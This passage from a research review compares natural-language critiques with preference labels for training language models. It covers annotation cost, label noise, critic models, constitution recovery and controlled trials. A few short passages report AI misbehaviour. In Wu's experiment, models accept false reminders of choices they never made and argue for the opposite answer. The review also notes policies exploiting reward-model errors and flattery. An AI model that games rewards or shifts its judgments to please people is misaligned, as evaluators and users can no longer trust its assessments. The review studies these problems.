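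Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose, but this may make their judgments worse. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking Too Much* (1991), students who analysed their reasons before rating brands of strawberry jam agreed with experts less than students who simply rated the jams. The same happened when students chose university courses. People who look for reasons may give too much weight to those that are easy to put into words. For chatbot answers, length and formatting are easier to describe than whether an explanation makes sense.

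### When reasons improve labels

Asking for reasons has had the opposite effect in a task closer to annotation. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. Some workers also had to copy a passage from the page to support their judgment. Across about 10,000 judgments, these workers were more reliable and, once they had some experience, took almost no extra time. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusions in a longer study, *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*.

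These results don't contradict the jam experiment. A relevant passage is either on the page or not, and looking for it makes the worker read more carefully. Students judging the taste of jam have nothing comparable to check. Annotators who judge a program or a factual answer are in much the same position as the search workers, while those who judge a poem are closer to the students.

The difference in the task also explains why these rationales took so much less time than the three-minute critiques by Scheurer and colleagues' annotators. The search workers only had to point to text they had already read, while the annotators had to find the worst fault in a new summary and describe it in their own words.

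More reliable labels are worth paying for because developers may not notice bad ones. Wu trained small reward models on a public preference dataset with some labels reversed at random. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. But reversing about 16% halved the average difference between the model's scores for the better and worse answers. For a larger model, it took about 33% to halve that difference.

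Errors did the most damage on pairs with similar scores. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score nearly destroyed the signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest difference left it mostly intact. Developers who can afford rationales for only some of their data could therefore start with the pairs that a reward model scores most similarly.

### Annotators with a model's help

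Some faults are hard for people to find. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to critique summaries by imitating human critiques (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Evaluators who read the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than evaluators who worked alone. Some of those flaws were in summaries that people had written to mislead.

OpenAI's later system, CriticGPT, did the same for code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, reported that for naturally occurring bugs, evaluators preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than the reviewers did, and it found errors in training data that people had rated as flawless.

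CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a reviewer to mark correct code as wrong. People who worked with it helped mainly by rejecting these false criticisms, so each pair of person and model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone and caught about as many real ones.

These models are several generations old. Newer ones find more bugs but still make bad criticisms, such as the flawed critiques in the RM-NLHF study.

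HelpSteer3 and Community Alignment both kept annotators from using AI tools. Whether to allow these tools depends on what the feedback is for. In code review, a bug is worth reporting whether the annotator or an AI tool finds it. But annotators asked for their own preferences may repeat the model's opinion if they use AI tools, in which case the developer has paid human rates for machine feedback.

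### Complaints from users

Users comment on a chatbot's answers without being paid or asked. In *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend read a sample of conversations and found explicit feedback in up to 30% of them. They then used a language model to extract hundreds of thousands of examples from over a million conversations, far more than any project has collected by paying for critiques.

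But only 30% of conversations contain explicit feedback, and in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2026 study, only about half of the critical feedback seemed to apply to everyone who asks the same question. If that share also held for the 30%, about one conversation in seven would contain a comment suitable for changing the model for everyone. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different samples and use different definitions.

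Users also often ask a question because they don't know the answer, whereas annotators have time to check it against other sources. Users can reliably report that a reply was too long or missed the point, but they are less likely to notice a plausible factual error, and those who do may leave without reporting it.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of users' feedback, and not only whether it was positive, improved models on short, carefully written questions but not on longer, more complex ones. The usefulness of the feedback depended largely on the quality of the user's first prompt. A vague request often leads to a complaint about something the user never specified, which the model could only have guessed.

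User feedback therefore still takes work to filter. Developers need a model to find the comments, determine how widely each one applies, and discard those that are mistaken or malicious. Any error the model makes affects the training data.

### Models as critics

A model can also write all the feedback. Each critique then costs very little, and the main problem is the model's mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' 2023 experiment, InstructGPT's critiques of code were worse than human ones, but model critics have improved since then, partly because developers now train models specifically to write critiques.

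Wang and colleagues finetuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the HelpSteer3 critiques to act as a critic. A second model, trained on the human edits, then revised answers based on the critic's feedback. Only about two of ten critiques were useful for editing, and many of the critic's comments described how good an answer was without suggesting improvements.

The team dealt with this by generating more critiques, up to 64 per answer, and ranking them by how often they contained words such as "however", "improve" and "lack". They estimated that this gave them 16 useful critiques, or one in four. Discarding that many would be unreasonable if people wrote them, but it is affordable with a model. Variety was harder to get. After 16 critiques at one sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, new ones mostly repeated earlier points, and higher temperatures led to frequent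 false statements.

Using more critiques raised the score on Arena Hard, a test with difficult prompts, from 87.0 with two useful critiques per answer to 89.0 with 16. It was less clear how much the feedback itself contributed. An editing model trained without critiques scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, compared with 86.4 for a similar model trained with them, and the confidence intervals overlap. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the model without critiques scored higher, at 67.4 against 64.4, perhaps because a capable editor doesn't need critiques to fix a simple answer.

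A general-purpose model without this training gave feedback that was four to five times as long and often asked for more detail. Following that feedback made the answers about 60% longer and slightly lowered the Arena Hard score, from 85.0 to 84.6. Training on those revisions would mostly teach a model to write longer answers.

Models can also give reasons for choices they did not make. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two answers and explain the choice, then calmly told them they had chosen the other answer and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 first criticised an answer as unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as clear and relevant.

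The models that resisted could often rely on their earlier explanation, which was still in the conversation. In a second test, the models at first gave only their choice, without a reason. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false reminder 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, and three other models became significantly more likely to accept it. Six models still almost always noticed the false reminder. Explicit disagreement was much more effective. When the experimenter argued for the other answer, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

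These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current rates may be lower. The results still support having a model give its reasons before its verdict, as generative reward models do, and not telling it which answer anyone else prefers. A model that explains a label after the fact can probably argue just as fluently for the opposite label.

### Using the same feedback again

The cost of feedback depends on how often a developer can use each critique or label, as well as on its price. Imitation learning from language feedback needs new critiques once the policy has changed, because the policy's answers and their faults change too. A reward model trained on preference labels can keep scoring new answers.

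In the summarization experiment, Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on their 5,000 comparisons. On unseen pairs of summaries, it correctly predicted which one people preferred 73.4% of the time. They then used it to choose the best of 64 summaries for each of the 698 test posts, so it scored 44,672 new summaries without further human work. The 5,000 critiques produced 25,000 refinements, but only for the 5,000 posts that annotators had already read.

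Developers can remove much of this disadvantage by training a critic model on the human critiques. The HelpSteer3 critic was trained on about 82,000 answers with three human critiques each, and it can critique answers that no annotator has seen. Wang and colleagues used it to improve answers to about 22,600 prompts, then finetuned models on the improved answers. After finetuning, the model that had written the original answers scored 88.4 on Arena Hard, up from 85.0, without help from a critic or editor. Preference labels also contributed to this gain, since a model trained on preferences selected the best edited answers.

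Neither reward models nor critics stay useful indefinitely. Scheurer and colleagues also trained their reward model on 90,000 older comparisons from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which used posts from the same website. It was 68.6% accurate on their new summaries, compared with 73.4% when trained on just 5,000 of their own comparisons. The older labels came from other annotators judging other models' summaries. A critic trained on an earlier policy's mistakes probably becomes outdated in a similar way, so developers who reuse feedback still have to keep buying some.

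## Does written feedback make training easier to inspect?

Written feedback costs more than preference labels, but people can read it, which could make training easier to inspect in three ways. An auditor might be able to read the data and see what evaluators wanted, trace how each item changed the model, or understand the trained model itself. Written feedback clearly helps with the first, but its advantage for the other two is much less certain.

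### Reading the data

Suppose three evaluators compare the two summaries of the woman's post. One prefers A because it gives her reason for leaving, another prefers A because it is longer, and a third prefers B because it is shorter. The labels record two votes for A and one for B. An auditor who reads the rationales can also see that the second and third evaluators disagree about whether longer is better, and can remove the vote for A that rests on length alone.

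An auditor can count what evaluators cared about across a whole dataset. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) searched for keywords in the reasons annotators wrote for HelpSteer2 and in the survey answers in the PRISM dataset. Before talking to any model, PRISM participants described the principles that AI should follow.

| Theme | Reasons for preferences (HelpSteer2) | General principles (PRISM) |
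|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |

The counts depend on the model's faults as well as on the evaluators' values. Annotators comment on the answers in front of them, and Bell and colleagues point out that principles a model already follows rarely come up. The HelpSteer2 column alone therefore doesn't show that people hardly care about fairness.

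### Recovering reasons from labels

An auditor may not need written reasons if the labels reveal them. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to compress a set of labels into a constitution, a short list of written principles. They look for the constitution $c$, with at most $n$ principles, from which a language model $M$ can best reproduce the original preferences $p_o$:

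$$\max_{c}\; \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\; p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Their method has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An embedding model turns the principles into vectors, and an algorithm groups similar ones.
3. The method keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
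4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair. It decides which answer the principle favours, or that the principle is irrelevant.
5. The method drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions, and keeps the best.

GPT-4o predicted the human labels in AlpacaEval about as well without a constitution as with one, because its own choices already matched most of the annotators'. Findeis and colleagues therefore also ran the test with all the labels reversed. Given a constitution derived from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed labels on unseen pairs, compared with 27% without it. The constitution evidently contained some information about the labels, but reversing the choices GPT-4o made without it would have matched about 73% of them.

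The method also found some preferences that developers might not want. A principle favouring overly long answers predicted about 57% of choices in both PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers. In AlpacaEval, a preference for numbered lists predicted 73% of the choices it applied to.

A list of principles still leaves some decisions to the model that applies it, however. If one principle favours brevity and another favours detail, the model has to decide which matters more. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, compared ways of combining such principles across three datasets and six language models. A model that read the whole constitution predicted 64.5% of held-out labels. A simple majority vote among the principles predicted 60.7%, and the two procedures agreed only 73% of the time.

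Models also interpreted individual principles differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed roughly 73% of the time about which answer it favoured, compared with 81% when one model read it twice. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from the judging model's own preferences, which the constitution does not state. Rewriting vague principles brought the majority vote to within one percentage point of the judging model's accuracy, but the vote and the model still disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs.

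### Finding features before looking at the labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start with the differences between answers and use the labels only at the end:

1. An embedding model turns both answers into vectors, and the method subtracts one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each input with a few active features, then learns to reconstruct these differences. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
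2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the feature in words. Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if the results correlate significantly with its actual values.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature $z_j$ relates to the probability that answer A wins, while holding constant the difference in length $\ell$:

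$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

They applied the method to seven datasets. The table gives some of the features and the change in win rate associated with each.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
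| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Chatbot Arena's users voted against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers, while the annotators of HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, preferred responses that deflected requests for such answers. Developers who mix these datasets train on contradictory standards, and this method can find the contradiction without written reasons.

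Movva and colleagues scored predictions on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Their features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model. The features captured 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, where most of what the reward model had learned remained undescribed.

The method also misses correctness, which about half of the written reasons in HelpSteer3 mention. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct.

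Some Community Alignment annotators had explained their choices, but the method did not use these explanations. In a sample of 5,000 explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the pair's four active features, while 33.3% matched at least one of four inactive features chosen at random. But the model that judged the matches ignored whether the explanation and the feature agreed, so praise for a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The result therefore shows that the features often concern the right topic, but not that they capture the annotator's reason.

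### Correlation and testimony

A reason recovered from preference labels is a correlation between a feature of the responses and which response was chosen, so it can predict people's choices well and still be wrong about why they made them. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that mentioned sustainability were much less likely to be chosen. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. For instance, one user asked for outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting clothes or buying them second-hand. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, and one praised a restaurant recommendation for mentioning sustainable ingredients.

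Bell and colleagues give an example from HelpSteer2, in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers ask what this means. The preferred answer is longer and names the two unknown words, so a model trained only on the label might learn to favor more detail. But the annotator objected to the other answer's tone, because its request to rephrase the question in English seemed dismissive.

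An annotator's stated reason can rule out some guesses about why they preferred an answer, but people often don't know their own reasons, and some of their explanations are vague or invented. They may also leave out influences they haven't noticed. Some of the constitutions that Findeis and colleagues recovered from AlpacaEval favoured redundant answers, though the annotators probably didn't do so consciously.

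The correlation may better predict what a model will learn from labels because, as Movva and colleagues note, a model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the evaluators' choices. Stated reasons are more useful for finding out what the evaluators wanted. Researchers can test either kind of explanation with an experiment. In the flurk example, they could delete the words "in English" from the losing answer and see whether annotators still rejected it.

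It is less clear that stated reasons produce better principles. Bell and colleagues derived one constitution from HelpSteer2 labels alone and another partly from the annotators' reasons, and 41 of 51 people preferred the second for their own use. But half of the second constitution's principles came from the PRISM survey, and participants often praised its attention to safety, ethics and fairness, which the HelpSteer2 reasons seldom mention. When other participants rated the principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference for either set.

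No method can recover every reason from labels, so people would have to state some of them directly, such as the wish for an equal split in Flanigan and Si's example.

### Tracing the effect of one item

Reading a critique does not show how it changed the model, and some methods never train the policy on the critique itself. Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much of the text they keep, from those that train on full critiques to those that reduce a judgment to a single number. Imitation learning from language feedback trains the policy only on refinements, which are outputs revised in response to critiques. An auditor therefore has to read the refinements too, since they may leave part of a critique unaddressed or include changes that nobody requested.

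Researchers can inspect self-distillation from user messages more closely because it scores every token of an answer. They can colour the answer by these scores to show which words training will reinforce or penalise. In an example by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asked for a more formal version of an email, and the words "Hey", "Quick" and "Just" received strong penalties. Even unrelated messages occasionally produced weak rewards for words the model had been uncertain about.

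These maps make it possible to spot a misunderstanding before training. If a user complained about an email's length and the map penalised its greeting, a developer could discard the example. But the evidence so far consists of 24 illustrative conversations, and the maps leave much unexplained:

- They show how the model interpreted the message, which may not be what the user meant.
- They cover only the words of one answer. The update changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so the map cannot show whether emails to friends will become formal too.

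Changing the data and retraining gives more direct evidence of the data's effects, and it works with preference labels alone. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena labels on pairs where one answer refused a request and the other was usually unsafe, then trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), and other scores did not change significantly. Developers could run a similar experiment with critiques by removing every one that contains a particular complaint. However, this measures the effect of a group of examples, and retraining once for each example would take far too much compute.

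### Understanding the trained model

A model's weights remain hard to interpret even when its training data are readable. Training on a critique such as "B leaves out why she quit" slightly changes a very large number of parameters, and nothing marks which of those changes make the model include reasons. A model's written explanations of its own judgments are not a reliable substitute for interpretable weights, since generative reward models often reach correct verdicts with unsound critiques. An auditor can read every critique to learn what developers tried to teach, but still has to test the model on new prompts to find out what it learned.

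Such tests give mixed results. Stephan and colleagues trained models on written comments, and the models followed those comments on new prompts. But with existing methods, the models that followed a comment best where it applied also tended to change their responses most on prompts it wasn't about. Their own method, C3PO, reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it.

Bell and colleagues trained one model on each of their two constitutions, first with critiques and revisions guided by the principles and then with preference training. They gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and classified the answers themselves. The model whose constitution included the survey principles made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other model. Someone who had read both constitutions could have predicted that difference. But the models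 scored almost the same on a test of social stereotypes, although the constitution with the survey principles put more emphasis on fairness.

Another approach is to train models to explain their own behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions that came with a hint. It also taught the model new behaviour on questions about invented subjects. The model's explanations matched its new behaviour better than its original behaviour, even on invented questions held out from training. This is encouraging, but the behaviour was narrow, and the approach doesn't require a model to have learned from critiques instead of labels.

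### The 2023 safety argument

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues argued that imitation learning from language feedback is less likely than preference training to produce misgeneralised goals. A misgeneralised goal fits the training data but leads to the wrong behaviour on new prompts.

A written comment can remove the ambiguity that a preference label leaves, but in the language-feedback method only the refinement model and the selector receive the comment. Most of the critiques in the summarization experiment concerned missing information, so following them would usually make a summary longer as well as more complete. A policy that imitates such refinements could therefore learn to add the important facts or merely to write more, the same ambiguity that the labels had.

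Written feedback can remove the ambiguity if training uses it to constrain what the model learns. In the robot experiment by Hwang and colleagues, rationales made a reward model less likely to rely on misleading colours. But that method ties the reward to the rationale, whereas training a model to imitate refinements does not.

The other claim is that imitation is safer than maximising a reward. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may find any behaviour that the reward model overrates, including flattery, while a policy trained on refinements has a specific text to copy. The results of Stephan and colleagues give this some support. When both methods started from the same written comments, finetuning on revised answers changed the model's responses to irrelevant prompts only about half as much as training on preference pairs did. This advantage therefore comes from imitation, and developers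 could also get it by finetuning on human demonstrations. The experiment used Direct Preference Optimization, so it did not test a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

The 2023 experiments measured whether people preferred the summaries and whether the programs worked, so they did not test which goals the models had learned. A direct test would use training posts in which the better summary is always longer and more complete. Researchers could train one model on preference labels and another on critiques of the same summaries, then check which model still includes the important facts when asked for one short sentence.

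## Which kind of feedback gives the better model?

To find out whether written feedback or preference labels produce the better model, researchers have to train one model on each and keep everything else the same. A fair trial would hold four things equal:

- Annotator hours. A critique of a summary takes about three times as long as a comparison, so 5,000 critiques should compete with about 15,000 labels.
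- The starting model. A model that already follows instructions has a head start over one that only continues text.
- Computation at use. A system that writes 64 answers and keeps the best one does at least 64 times as much work as a model that writes one.
- Help from other models. If a stronger model writes the critiques or revises the answers, the trained model may benefit from that model's ability as well as from the feedback.

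Each of the main trials violates at least one of these conditions, sometimes favoring written feedback and sometimes labels.

### Five thousand critiques against five thousand comparisons

In a 2023 summarization experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, the same people wrote the critiques and made the comparisons, so annotator quality did not favor either method. The researchers compared GPT-3 finetuned on refinements with a reward model trained on the comparisons, which they used to pick the best of 64 summaries from an instruction-following version of GPT-3.

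In the first evaluation, choosing the best of 64 summaries did better than the model finetuned on refinements, which had a win rate of 31.3%. A second evaluation added a combined method, in which the model finetuned on refinements wrote 64 summaries and the reward model chose among them. The hours in the table are calculated from the average time per item.

| Method | Annotation for 5,000 posts | Win rate against human-written summaries |
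|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on human-written summaries | 272 hours | 35.4% |
| Finetuning on refinements | 253 hours | 36.0% |
| Best of 64, using comparisons | 85 hours | 45.1% |
| Finetuning on refinements, then best of 64 | 338 hours | 50.8% |

The 50.8% can be compared with the other figures in this table, but not with the 31.3% from the first evaluation. The same refinement-trained summaries were ranked in both evaluations, and their win rate was 4.7 points higher in the second.

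Preference labels gave the better model by nine points, with a third of the annotation time that natural-language feedback took. Their lead might have been larger with equal time. The reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 53.4% with 100 comparisons to 67.2% with 1,000 and 73.4% with 5,000, so another 10,000 would probably have helped.

However, the preference-label method had the advantage of more computation at use, because it wrote 64 summaries for every one that the finetuned models wrote. The starting models also differed, but this probably explains little of the lead. In the first evaluation, single summaries by the instruction-following model did worse than the finetuned models' summaries, so the lead must have come from choosing among many. Scheurer and colleagues used this method because it often does about as well as reinforcement learning. They did not train a policy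 on the labels and have it write one summary per post, which would have been a fairer comparison with the models finetuned on refinements.

The combined result suggests that using both kinds of feedback works better than using either alone. Adding the reward model raised the refinement-trained model's win rate by 14.8 points. Finetuning on refinements raised the best-of-64 win rate by 5.7 points, about twice the standard error of the difference, although this step also changed the starting model. But the combined method took four times as much annotation time as the labels alone. Annotators could have made about 20,000 comparisons in the same time, and the experiment did not test a reward model trained on that many.

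Labels could also improve the refinements. Evaluators preferred the refinement chosen by the reward model to a random one 63.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the refinement chosen by the language model that selected the training data.

### Trials that leave out one side

Two other experiments are used to support claims about efficiency, but one includes no model trained on preference labels, and most of the "textual feedback" in the other comes from automatic scores.

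In *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023) finetuned Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model, on 1,000 records. Each record contained a prompt, an answer, a critique of the answer's good and bad points, and the annotator's revision. The finetuned model could criticise and revise other models' answers. On 80 test questions, GPT-4 preferred the finetuned model's revisions to ChatGPT's original answers 56.6% of the time after one round of revision and 65.9% after five. Human judges preferred the first-round revisions 58.2% of the time.

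Jin and colleagues took this as a sign that models learn more easily from critiques than from comparisons, but they trained no model on comparisons. With only 80 questions, a win rate of 56.6% is little more than one standard error above an even split. The test was also uneven at inference, because it compared ChatGPT alone with ChatGPT followed by up to five rounds of revision. And every record included a revised answer, so the model learned from demonstrations as well as critiques.

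The same paper has a better test of what the critiques contributed, using 486 prompts and three versions of the training data:

| Comparison | Human judges | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft and revision, against revision only | 58.5% | 68.8% |
| Draft, critique and revision, against revision only | 64.0% | 70.0% |
| Draft, critique and revision, against draft and revision | 54.0% | 56.9% |

Much of the gain comes from having a draft to revise, and the critique adds a few points. But in the summarization experiment, a model that wrote a critique before its refinement did worse than one trained on refinements alone.

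Writing a critique seems to be harder than following one. On a scale from 1 to 5, ChatGPT gave the Falcon model 4.90 for following detailed critiques, but only 3.2 for finding known faults by itself. ChatGPT's own critiques scored 3.7. More records helped up to about 800, after which the gains levelled off.

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) reports the other experiment. Its method, ALT, works like a feedback-conditional policy, except that the comment on each summary is a single word, from "Excellent" to "Horrible". When the trained model is used, the prompt asks for an excellent summary. In exactly half of the comparisons, GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to those of a model trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, although ALT was trained on 19,000 prompts and PPO on 116,000.

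But the feedback on these summaries came from a reward model's scores, not from comments written by a person or model. The method divided the scores into five equal groups and gave each group a word. The reward model was trained on human preference labels, so both methods being compared learned from labels. The saving is also smaller than it sounds, because it counts only prompts. ALT generated 96 summaries per prompt, about 1.8 million in all, and the reward model had to score them.

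One comparison in the paper suggests that using words helps. Quark, an otherwise similar method, marks the five groups with newly invented tokens instead, and its summaries won only 36% of the time against PPO. Words probably work better because the model has already learned what "Excellent" means.

When Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced the five words with free-form comments from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the win rate against PPO fell to 33%, and the model was no better than before training (51%). This may be because GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary. Luo and colleagues have since made a similar method work with free-form comments from a newer model, though mainly in mathematics and reasoning.

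### Three kinds of feedback on the same prompts

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment*, came closer to a fair trial. They started every model from Vicuna-7B, used the same 30,000 prompts, and had each finished model write one answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo provided the feedback in one of three forms:

- Critique: GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested improvements to Vicuna's answer, and Vicuna rewrote it.
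- Refinement: GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the answer itself.
- Preference: GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the better of two answers by Vicuna.

The team turned all the feedback into preference pairs. For critiques and refinements, they labeled the rewritten answer as better than the original. The final model's training data therefore contained no critique text, so this trial tests critiques as a way to produce better pairs. The next table gives GPT-4's average scores for the final models, on a scale from 1 to 5.

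| Feedback | Reward model and PPO | Direct Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| None (Vicuna-7B) | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Critiques only | 3.58 | 3.68 |
| Refinements only | 3.62 | 3.60 |
| Preferences only | 3.83 | 3.78 |
| One kind per prompt, at random | 3.69 | 3.69 |
| All three kinds for every prompt | 3.56 | 3.59 |
| One kind per prompt, by uncertainty | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Preference labels gave the best model of any single kind of feedback with both training methods, even though the helper model contributed least to them, since it only had to pick an answer. Human annotators would also have needed longer to write critiques and refinements, so a comparison at equal annotation time would have favoured preferences further.

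The preference-trained reward model was nevertheless the least accurate on held-out pairs, at 73.5%, compared with 86.5% for the one trained on critiques. Two thirds of the test pairs compared a rewritten answer with its original, so a reward model could score well by recognising rewritten text, an ability that is little help in training a policy.

The best models came from choosing the kind of feedback by Vicuna's uncertainty about its own answer. Yu and colleagues measured uncertainty by perplexity, which is low when the model gave each word it wrote a high probability. To decide which feedback suits which prompts, they estimated the information gain of a pair:

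$$IG = H(p) - H(p^*)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the starting model writes the better answer, given that it writes one of the two, and $p^*$ is the same probability for an ideal model that favours high-reward answers. $H$ is the entropy in bits. If $p$ is 0.5 and $p^*$ is 0.95, the gain is 1 − 0.29, or 0.71 bit. If $p$ is already 0.95 and $p^*$ is 0.99, the gain is only 0.21 bit.

In a trial with 500 other prompts, critiques gave a slightly higher gain than the other types of feedback where Vicuna was most certain. Refinements did best in the middle third, and preferences did best where Vicuna was least certain. The team followed this pattern when assigning feedback to the main dataset.

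The measure can, however, give a negative gain for a pair that would correct a serious mistake. If the starting share is 0.05 and the ideal is 0.5, the gain is −0.71 bit. The experiments are better evidence, but they only partly support the theory. Yu and colleagues tried all six ways of assigning the three kinds of feedback to the three groups, and scored the results with an open reward model. With Direct Preference Optimization, their own assignment did best (1.010). The second-best (0.890) used preferences where Vicuna was most certain and refinements where it was least certain, which the theory would not predict. Three of the six assignments did worse than preferences alone (0.798), so mixing kinds of feedback does not guarantee improvement.

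The reward model that scored these results also supplied the rewards for the information-gain estimates, so its scores may favour the chosen assignment. But six researchers who compared answers to 300 prompts also preferred the mixed-feedback model to the preference-only one. With Direct Preference Optimization, they favoured the mixed-feedback model in 51.4% of cases and the preference-only model in 19.1%. With PPO, the figures were 33.8% and 17.9%, and nearly half the pairs were tied.

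### When annotator time is nearly equal

Written feedback did better than pairwise choices in a small experiment with a robot arm, and it took people less time. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) asked ten people to teach the arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person answered 20 queries by choosing between two recorded movements and another 20 by commenting on one movement, for example "move farther from the stove". Half of the people started with the choices and half with the comments.

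The method turns a comment into comparisons. A trained encoder represents the movement as a vector $\phi$ and the comment as a vector $\psi$, and their sum $\phi + \psi$ represents an imaginary movement that follows the comment. The reward model learns to prefer $\phi + \psi$ to both $\phi$ and $\phi + \psi'$, where $\psi'$ represents a comment that the person could have made but didn't. The comparison with $\phi + \psi'$ assumes that people mention the change that matters most to them, and it lets one comment produce several training pairs.

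People rated the language method 23.9% higher on average, and it learned their preferences significantly faster. They also took 11.3% less time to answer a query with it, including typing. Nine of the ten people found the language method time-efficient, while only one found comparisons time-efficient. However, eight found comparisons convenient, and six found the language method convenient.

However, the language method had an advantage because Yang and colleagues had already trained its encoder on recorded movements and 297 sentences describing differences in speed, distance from the pan and success at grasping the spoon. These were the qualities that mattered in the task, and the robot might not have been able to use a comment about anything else. The experiment also differed greatly from finetuning a language model, since it involved training a small reward model to choose among recorded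 movements.

Commenting saved time because people had to watch only one movement to comment, but two to compare. Comments are relatively quick to collect when watching or reading takes most of the time. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots, participants completed only about 41 of the 153 planned comparisons in the 30 minutes allowed. Open-ended feedback on the same kind of task averaged 73 words per person.

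When answers are long, marking passages adds little to the time needed to compare them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators read two long answers to a difficult question. Choosing the better one took 419 seconds on average, while choosing and also marking the passages they liked or disliked took 455 seconds, 9% more. Each disliked passage could yield another preference pair, so a pair of answers produced 10.4 training pairs on average instead of one. In 100 hours, annotators could provide about 860 choices alone, or about 790 choices with marked passages, which would yield some 8,200 training pairs. Many of those pairs concern the same answers, so they are worth less than 8,200 separate judgments.

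This design is the closest to an equal-cost trial, but it adds detailed feedback to a label instead of replacing it. No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare critiques alone with preference labels alone at equal annotator cost. Some studies keep the data equal instead. *RLBFF* (2025), for example, uses a baseline Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same prompts and answers as the new models. Even with equal numbers of examples, the costs differ if one kind of feedback takes longer to write.

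Many recent trials compare natural-language feedback with scalar rewards rather than with preference labels. In one such trial, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained reward models on a stronger model's assessments of short stories. When the reward model learned only from the numerical scores, the policy began exploiting its errors within 200 steps of every update. Reward models that learned from the full written assessments were much less prone to this, but they also reasoned in words before scoring, which the score-only model could not do.

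### Results by type of task

Preference labels have their clearest advantage in summarization. They beat refinements in the 2023 experiment, with the help of 64 samples. They also beat both critiques and refinements in the trial by Yu and colleagues, where every model wrote one answer. The table gives GPT-4's scores for each task in that trial.

| Task and training method | Critiques | Refinements | Preferences | Mixture by uncertainty |
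|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, PPO | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.74 | 4.02 |
| Summaries, Direct Preference Optimization | 3.67 | 3.44 | 4.11 | 4.32 |
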